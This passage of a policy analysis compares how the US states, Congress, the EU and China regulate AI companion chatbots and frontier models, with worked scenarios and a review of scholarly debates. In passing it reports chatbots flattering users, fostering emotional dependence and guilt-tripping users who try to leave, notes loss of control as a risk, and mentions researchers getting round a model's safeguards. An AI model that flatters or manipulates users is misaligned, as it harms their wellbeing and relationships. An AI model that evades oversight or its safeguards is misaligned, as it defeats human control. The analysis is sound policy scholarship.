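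The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether this meant only laws on frontier developers or also laws on companion chatbots. If it covered both, children could lose the protection of the companion chatbot laws and get nothing comparable in return, because the proposed duty of care concerns only catastrophes.

The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. They disagree about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar says any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

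### Federal bills on chatbots and minors

Bills to protect children from chatbots have proceeded separately. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human, six times as often as New York's law requires for adults.

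The main House bill is the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), a large package that covers chatbots, social media and children's privacy. The Congressional Record shows that in June 2026 its manager, Brett Guthrie, moved to pass it under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The text prepared for the House floor (2026) overrides state chatbot laws only where they conflict with it, and expressly lets states give minors greater protection. Because the federal rules would be a minimum, companies would also have to follow the stricter ones in California and New York, so the bill would do little to reduce the variety of state laws that companies complain about.

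Republicans appear to have made concessions on preemption to get the House child safety package this far (Whitford, 2026, *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’*). The package would also order the National Institutes of Health to study chatbots and minors' mental health for four years, covering benefits as well as risks, including loneliness, social skills and suicidal thoughts. The study could supply evidence that the month-long trials in adults could not, but its results would arrive long after the newest state laws took effect.

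Neither the GUARD Act nor the KIDS Act is law, and both face the same deadline in January as the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | State laws on model developers | State laws on chatbots | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Mostly blocked for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Open to lawsuits and loss of funding | Same, but child safety laws exempt from the proposed federal law | In force; cannot itself override state laws |
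| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Mostly kept | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic risk blocked in three areas | Laws protecting minors kept | In committee; revised text awaited |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Overridden, extent unknown | Unknown | No text published |
| KIDS Act, June 2026 | Not its subject | Overridden only where they conflict; stronger protection for minors allowed | Not enacted |

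### Do the two approaches compete for support?

The clearest sign that the two subjects compete for committee time comes from Cruz's committee. Cruz cancelled a markup due before the August recess, at which members would have amended the AI bill and voted on it, and said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. But this is only his explanation for a single cancelled meeting, and the disputes over testing and federal power might have delayed the bill anyway. By September Cruz was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar and said the committee might hold a markup after all.

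Exempting child safety laws from a federal preemption bill could also weaken support for capability rules, because parents' groups would have less reason to oppose the bill and supporters of SB 53 might have to oppose it without them. Proposals have moved toward such an exemption. The 2025 moratorium threatened both child safety laws and capability rules, while the FRONTIER Act preserves protections for minors and singles out state laws on frontier developers.

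So far, this has not divided the opposition much. Blackburn rejected a moratorium even with a child safety exception, and hundreds of state legislators opposed the June draft even though it mostly left chatbot laws alone. Groups worried about catastrophic risk have also used child safety to defend the states' powers in general. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that state laws already did far more on child safety and consumer protection. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports a similar argument from critics who call the states a first line of defence against chatbots that threaten children.

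The states' record gives some support to the view that the two causes help each other. Of the 12 states with AI companion laws in September 2026, two (California and New York), or about 17%, also had a law for frontier developers. Of the other 38 states, only one (Illinois), or about 3%, was known to have such a law. If passing one kind of law made a legislature less willing to pass the other, we would expect the opposite pattern. These numbers are far too small to prove much, and California and New York regulate many things that other states do not.

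Protecting children from chatbots seems to be the easier cause. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed laws on companion chatbots but none on frontier models. In October all three joined the suits against OpenAI that also seek limits on self-improving models. Concern about children gave them a reason to confront the company, and they used the suits to raise the danger from its most capable systems as well. Regulating products and regulating models compete for time in Congress, but the two approaches seem to share many supporters outside it.

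### Should Washington and the states divide the work?

A natural compromise would let Washington regulate frontier models and let the states protect consumers. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". A stolen model or an AI-assisted cyberattack could affect the whole country, and state officials don't have the intelligence agencies' information about foreign threats. Developers also train a single model for use in all states, so contradictory rules on training would be hard to follow. King adds that such rules could force companies to build separate products for different states or to leave some states.

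The states have better claims to consumer protection. Their attorneys general already bring such cases, and their courts hear most injury suits. A company can also vary a product by location more cheaply than it can retrain a model, for example by switching off a chatbot's memory for children in New York. Different state rules could produce evidence about which protections work.

However, a single change to a model can affect both national security and the people who talk to it. Suppose a developer trains a new model by rewarding it for completing long tasks and for pleasing its users. This training could make the model better at breaking into computers and more likely to encourage a teenager's dependence on it. Federal assessors would look for the hacking ability but might ignore the risk of dependence, and a state might learn about that risk only after children had used the product.

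The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why it matters where Congress draws the line between developing a model and deploying it, since the model's flattery arose in training but reached users only after release. Under the June draft, a state could have punished a company whose chatbot flattered children, but could not have told developers which rewards to use in training. A law requiring developers to test an unreleased model for flattery would also have been legally doubtful, because the draft treats safety evaluations before deployment as part of development. States might therefore have had to wait until a model harmed users before acting.

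The FRONTIER Act draws a better line because it divides the work mainly by type of risk. A state could probably require tests for flattery or emotional dependence before release, at least to protect minors, while the federal government dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. State and federal rules would still overlap somewhat. A state's rules on flattery could lead a developer to retrain its model for the whole country, and a federal order suspending a model could take away a companion that people relied on. To deal with the first problem, federal assessors could tell state attorneys general what they learn about a model's effects on users, even when those effects fall short of a catastrophe. Congress could reduce the second by requiring the commerce secretary to consider existing users when setting the terms of an order.

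## What each approach reaches, misses and costs

Many overlapping rules already apply to companies or will apply in 2027, so companies cannot wait for Congress to divide the work of regulating AI between the federal government and the states. The table compares the main rules.

| Regime | Trigger | Who is bound | When the duty applies | What must be proved | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
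| China's companion Measures | Sustained emotional interaction with a human-like service | Provider serving the public in mainland China | Before launch and during use | Breach of a duty; for dependence, perhaps also damage to relationships | Order to stop the service |
| China's filing rules for generative AI | A public service that could sway opinion | Provider | Before launch | Missing assessment or filing | Suspension of the service |
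| EU ban on manipulation | A manipulative or deceptive technique | Anyone who supplies or uses the system in the EU | From the first offer or use | The technique, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developer | From training onwards | A neglected duty; no injury | Recall of the model |
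| California's SB 243 and SB 1119 | A chatbot able to sustain a relationship | Operator | Before release and during use; main duties towards children from July 2027 | A violation; also an injury in private suits | $15,000 per affected child |
| New York's S9051B | Any of 12 features offered to a minor | Operator | During use, from January 2027 | The feature, and knowledge of the user's age or no adequate age check | Destruction of the algorithm |
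| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developer | From the start of training | A missing document, broken commitment or late report | $1 million per violation |
| Australia's online safety code | Risk of restricted material | Provider, and sites that distribute models | Before and during use | Failure to assess or control the risk | A$49.9 million |
| US injury lawsuits | An injury | The chatbot's maker, perhaps also its model supplier | After the harm | A defect, negligence or deception that caused the injury | Damages |
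| US export order of June 2026 | A security risk asserted by the commerce secretary | The developer named in the letter | Immediately | Nothing in public | Criminal penalties |

A large fine matters little if a regulator can rarely prove the violation. No regime in the table combines easy proof with a large fine when an AI companion fosters dependence in an adult. In China, a violation can be easy to prove, but the fines are small. The EU can impose a large fine, but only with proof of significant harm. Adults in the US have at most a notice, a crisis referral and the right to sue afterwards.

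### A companion app with 50,000 users

Suppose a startup sells AI partners built on a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It has 50,000 users, some of them under 18, and earns $2 million a year.

China would regulate this app most closely. On Latham & Watkins' reading, the startup must complete an assessment before launch, whatever its size. It has far too few users to need a further one. It may not offer minors a virtual partner. The largest fine, about $30,000, is 1.5% of its revenue, so an order to stop the service is a greater threat.

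In the EU, the startup would not need this kind of assessment. It would have to tell users that they are talking to AI and avoid harmful manipulation. The maximum fine for such manipulation would be 7% of its turnover, or $140,000. A privacy regulator could probably act sooner, as Italy's did against Replika.

California's SB 243 requires a crisis protocol and lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. If thirty users each claimed the minimum for one violation, it would cost the startup as much as the largest Chinese fine. From July 2027, the startup must also assess the risks to children if it allows them as users, but it needs no audit until 2032. SB 53 does not apply to the startup, and neither do the federal government's measures on models and chips.

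Gradual harm is the most likely to escape all these rules. Over two years, a 40-year-old man might give up his friends for an AI partner that never pleads, lies or mentions suicide. Teo and colleagues call this kind of weakness an "emergent vulnerability" because it develops through the relationship itself, whereas the law usually protects groups that can be identified in advance, such as children. China's ban on inducing dependence could in principle cover him, but no published standard defines when dependence begins. If he downloaded the model and ran the character on his own computer, none of these governments would have a provider to regulate.

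### An update that makes a general chatbot more flattering

Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users receives an update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The new version praises bad decisions and agrees with people's suspicions about their families.

The newest state laws address flattery by chatbots most directly, but only for minors. New York will ban chatbots from flattering minors starting in January. California will restrict it from July and require a new risk assessment when an operator substantially modifies a chatbot, though a company could argue that a change of tone is not substantial. Adults in both states would have to sue after an injury.

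The EU's systemic-risk duties would probably cover the model, since a chatbot this popular is likely to run on one above the threshold. But the developer could test for hacking and large-scale political persuasion, as the Code of Practice expects, without testing for flattery. The Commission might learn of the problem only from reports of deaths or serious psychological harm. China's Measures would apply only if the assistant had become a lasting emotional presence for its users. They require a new assessment when new technology substantially changes the service, but a different training reward may not count as new technology. The US government's classified test measures hacking, so its results would probably not change.

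Even a small risk matters when an update reaches this many people. If it seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 people, which is the companion app's entire user base. Families and doctors would see individual cases, but only the company would have the data to find the pattern.

Some of the harm would fall on people who never used the chatbot. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering AI were less willing to apologise after a conflict. The person owed an apology has no transcript to show a regulator and no injury that a court would recognise. The EU's manipulation ban counts harm to other people, but only if it is significant, so an ordinary quarrel would not qualify.

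### A hacking model for vetted firms

The third example is a closed model from a large American developer. It was trained with more than 10^26 operations, finds and exploits software flaws, and has no companion features. The developer offers it to 100 vetted firms. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says the government cleared about the same number of American companies for Mythos 5 in June.

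In the United States, SB 53 requires this model's developer to publish a safety framework and a release report. The federal government can ask to test the model, influence the choice of firms and, if it disagrees with the developer, try to use export law again. No US companion law applies to the model.

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply if any of the 100 firms receives the model in the EU. If all of them are American, the developer has very few duties under EU law, even though criminals could use a similar model against European hospitals. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited weeks for an invitation to use Mythos.

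If a Chinese company did the same thing, China's filing system probably would not apply, because a model offered only to a few vetted firms is not a service to the public. But the Chinese government can intervene without a rule written for AI models. Hogue-Spears recounts that in April 2026 the state planning commission ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that builds AI agents, after the deal had been completed.

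A small hospital outside the 100 firms has no legal right to use the model or to be told about the flaws it finds. Compute thresholds do not help, because they set developers' obligations as capability rises but do little to determine who may obtain it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes. If attackers obtain a comparable open-weight model six months later, the hospital will have to defend itself with whatever it has been able to buy by then.

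### Uses, models or companies

Engineers judge a self-driving car by how it performs on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on a model's general dangers, such as whether it could evade human control. Lawmakers face a similar choice between regulating what AI products do to their users and regulating what AI models can do.

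Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for downstream defences in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). They use the example of phishing, where a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the web page behind the link. A model that refused every such request would also refuse to write ordinary business emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to place most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. They make exceptions for a few kinds of output, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context.

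Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it fits emotional harm less well. People can become dependent on a companion chatbot without misusing it. The chatbot also has much of the relevant context, because the harm occurs in the conversation, and often nothing like an email scanner checks its replies before they reach the user. But the user's situation still matters, since the same affectionate message might comfort a widower and help to isolate a teenager.

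Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer and AI policy researcher, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The GPT-4o episode supports this, because OpenAI fixed the flattery for every user at once by restoring an earlier model. Asking each company that used GPT-4o to filter out flattery would have been slower and less reliable.

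*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) examines what governments should do about dangerous capabilities. It argues that an intervention is more extraordinary, and harder to justify, the more it responds to harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic did all three. SB 53 does the first two mildly, but a legislature debated and passed it.

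Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, such as helping schools, hospitals and power grids find flaws in their own systems, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. They note that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding some software flaws, and that defenders benefited because anyone could use the tools.

Opponents of Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that attackers will not wait for hospitals to strengthen their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has been bad at providing. They reply that restrictions gain only a few months, because open-weight models are close behind, so the government has to build the defences anyway. They also accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. Both sides therefore see some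 value in a short delay, and their disagreement is about compulsory and open-ended restrictions.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that governments cannot safely wait to see how people use the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that models solve problems better when told to think step by step. Safeguards can fail, and capabilities spread quickly. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted the parameters online within a week. Rules for banks or power companies would not stop criminals who might obtain a highly capable model.

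The paper therefore proposes safety standards for developers, reports to regulators and enforcement, possibly including licences. Several of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthens the paper's case, because the models responsible were still in testing. A rule that applied only once customers were using them would have come too late.

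The most serious objection is to licences, because a mistaken forecast could keep a useful model from the public. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do with new drugs. According to an analysis in Lawfare, such a system could stifle innovation, though some government review will probably be necessary.

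Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends compulsory testing by comparing frontier models to aircraft, because both are valuable and can kill people if designed badly. In a passage quoted in Open's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (2026), he wrote that regulators should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. That works only if tests can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. The government tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and researchers reported a way round them within days. This supports continued monitoring after release, which Anderljung and colleagues also propose.

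Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that spend the most on frontier research. They compare these companies to banks, because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some dangers at an AI company also involve more than any single model. A spy could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage the safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately could also be dangerous together, such as a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does.

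Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that rules triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Under their own approach, a large company might have to report regularly on dangerous new tendencies in anything it trains or offers. In the flattery example, this requirement would avoid a dispute about whether the update had produced a new model. They were thinking of deception and catastrophic risks, but a legislature could require the same reports to cover effects on users.

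Companies might try to avoid the rules by dividing their research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies, though they think the leading companies would need special supervision anyway. The companion app is already an example of this gap, because it can harm its users even if the company behind it is far below their suggested threshold of $1 billion a year.

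Chinese legal scholars have proposed dividing responsibility instead of choosing one target. A contributor to ChinaFile describes several drafts of a general AI law. One, from the China University of Political Science and Law, would make a model's developer fully liable alongside the product company if the developer knew or should have known of misuse, with exemptions for open-source models. Another, from Nanjing University, would divide liability among developers, providers, deployers and users according to their fault, control and contribution to the harm. Neither draft is law. The Nanjing version would suit a companion app well. A startup that told its character to beg would bear most of the liability, and the model's developer would share it only if the model's training had contributed to the harm.

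### Companions as a health risk

A public-health approach starts with the person who may be harmed, regardless of the size of the model or company. Brookings contrasts chatbots with drugs and medical devices, which take about nine and seven years respectively to reach the American market. It identifies three dangers to children: missing safeguards, addictive design and the replacement of real relationships. It therefore supports keeping AI companions away from everyone under 18.

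ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* makes the best case against banning companions for minors. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues that a ban would deprive them of round-the-clock support and a private place to practise social skills or explore their identity. Adults would also have to prove their age. Some bills define companions so broadly that they would cover Apple's Siri. ITIF would rather give parents better controls and more information about what companions discuss.

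Supporters of a ban can reply that a drug company may not sell children an untested medicine just because some of them say it helps. The benefits ITIF lists need evidence as much as the harms do. But Brookings acknowledges that research on the harms of AI companions is only beginning, and medical regulators normally handle uncertainty by requiring trials. The comparison with medicine is therefore a better argument for compulsory testing than for a permanent ban.

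Those tests would have to be much faster than drug trials. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a nine-year approval process would have kept the original version off the market until late 2031. Regulators also cannot yet set a safe limit on a companion's warmth, as they can for the dose of a drug. Teo and colleagues think that more human-like behaviour probably brings both more benefit and more harm, and that nobody yet has an adequate theory of when a companion becomes harmful.

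### The costs of acting early, watching users and covering small firms

Whether a government should act on predicted harm or wait for actual harm depends partly on which mistakes it could correct. A regulator can wait longer for evidence about a closed model than about an open-weight one, because the developer can still withdraw a closed model after release. The US framework of August 2026 reviews only closed models, although open-weight models have the stronger case for early review.

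Restricting a closed model too early also has drawbacks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that Washington's changes of direction confuse markets and are bad for investors, and that they did little for security.

If governments wait for proof that AI companions cause harm, some users will already have suffered. A legislature can easily repeal a ban on companions guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, and few people would miss the tactic while the ban lasted. Taking away a whole companion is harder to undo, as Doubao's users found. Governments can therefore restrict particular tactics on fairly modest evidence, but they should have stronger evidence before they force a company to withdraw characters that people already depend on. They could also apply strict new design rules to new characters first.

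Product-effect rules and capability rules also threaten freedom in different ways. A company's software has to analyse private conversations to detect a suicidal user, while keeping a hacking model from criminals means somebody has to decide who may use it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restricting access concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies, while governments spend too little on protecting everyone else's computers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that Washington has used economic coercion to gain control of frontier AI while rarely mentioning regulation.

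An official who controls access to AI models could also influence what chatbots tell people. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration might secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of its release. Americans would then have something like China's content rules, but unlike China's, the rules would be secret.

Governments could reduce both dangers. A developer can use invented conversations to test a new model for flattery or clinging, without reading anyone's messages. These tests cannot identify a real person in danger, however, so crisis protection will always require some monitoring. Published criteria for access would let an excluded company challenge a decision.

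Risk assessments can also burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a proper assessment costs $100,000. That would be $2 per user for the maker of the companion app and 0.02 cents per user for the maker of the general chatbot, although each user of the companion app may be at greater risk. A law that exempts small companies leaves out many companion apps, but one that exempts nobody may protect the largest companies from competition.

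Broad duties can also burden businesses that pose almost no risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI used in important decisions about people. They think a business could have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Bans on specific behaviour, such as begging users to stay, cost a small companion app the least because they require little paperwork. Governments could reserve detailed assessments for apps with many users. China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users suits this better than one based on revenue or training compute, because it reflects how many people a product could affect. A smaller app might still need an assessment if it offered romantic characters to teenagers.

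### Does China regulate relationships and the United States capability?

The events of summer 2026 suggest a simple contrast between China, which worries about people's attachment to chatbots, and the United States, which worries about what models can do. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University draws a related contrast between the draft Chinese Measures and the first New York and California companion laws. Xin says the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how far an artificial relationship should go, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. In Xin's account, China regards users as vulnerable and wants developers to build social values into the product. An opinion article in Asia Times also says the American approach trusts informed users to make their own choices.

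That fairly described the American laws of 2025, at least for adults, but it no longer describes the rules for children. California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B restrict affection, flattery and memory in more detail than China's Measures do. More American states have laws on relationships with AI than on AI capability. By September 2026, 12 states had laws on companion chatbots and only three were known to have laws on frontier developers.

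The contrast fits the federal government better, since it has restricted chips and models but has passed no law on AI companions. But its interest in models is recent. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* dates the new phase to the first half of 2026. The Trump administration had mostly opposed restrictions on frontier developers until Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

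China's filing system complicates the other half of the claim. It controls releases more formally than anything in American law, but it doesn't have to be slow. Baidu, a Chinese search company, released its Ernie Bot chatbot on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. Companies had filed 346 generative AI services by April 2025, according to Hogue-Spears.

China's pre-launch review mainly examines the content a service might produce, not whether it could hack into a bank, so it is better described as control of public information than as a capability rule. In Hogue-Spears' view, China could add tests of hacking ability without a new legal theory, because companies already have to submit evidence before launch. A non-binding government framework from September 2025 grades AI systems by their intelligence and scale of use and lists loss of control as a risk. The limits on foreign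 access that the Ministry of Commerce has discussed would go further by restricting access according to capability.

A more accurate comparison would start from the powers each government already had. One contributor to ChinaFile calls China's approach to generative AI hands-on and the American one hands-off, and argues that both continue earlier internet policies. China already supervised online content and limited children's use of games. The US government already controlled exports and tracked foreign hackers through its intelligence agencies, while the states had consumer protection law and courts that hear injury claims. The states also have reason to focus on notices and children, because free-speech law makes limits on what a chatbot may say to adults harder to defend. The EU had long regulated products sold across its single market, and it put both kinds of rule into one act.

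Other countries don't fit the contrast any better. Australia extended a system for harmful online content. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, and Singapore has set up a scheme to evaluate generative AI. Japan has a law to promote AI, with guidelines for business. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

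Another ChinaFile contributor pictures the risks of AI as a pyramid, with frontier dangers such as biological weapons at the top, issues such as privacy and liability in the middle, and effects on work, mental health and relationships at the base. The contributor thinks the base may matter most in the long run, though governments have experimented with it far less than with frontier safety. Companion laws are an exception, but most of them protect children or people in a crisis. No agency in the United States or Europe has the specific job of noticing a man who slowly gives up his friends but is not in a crisis.
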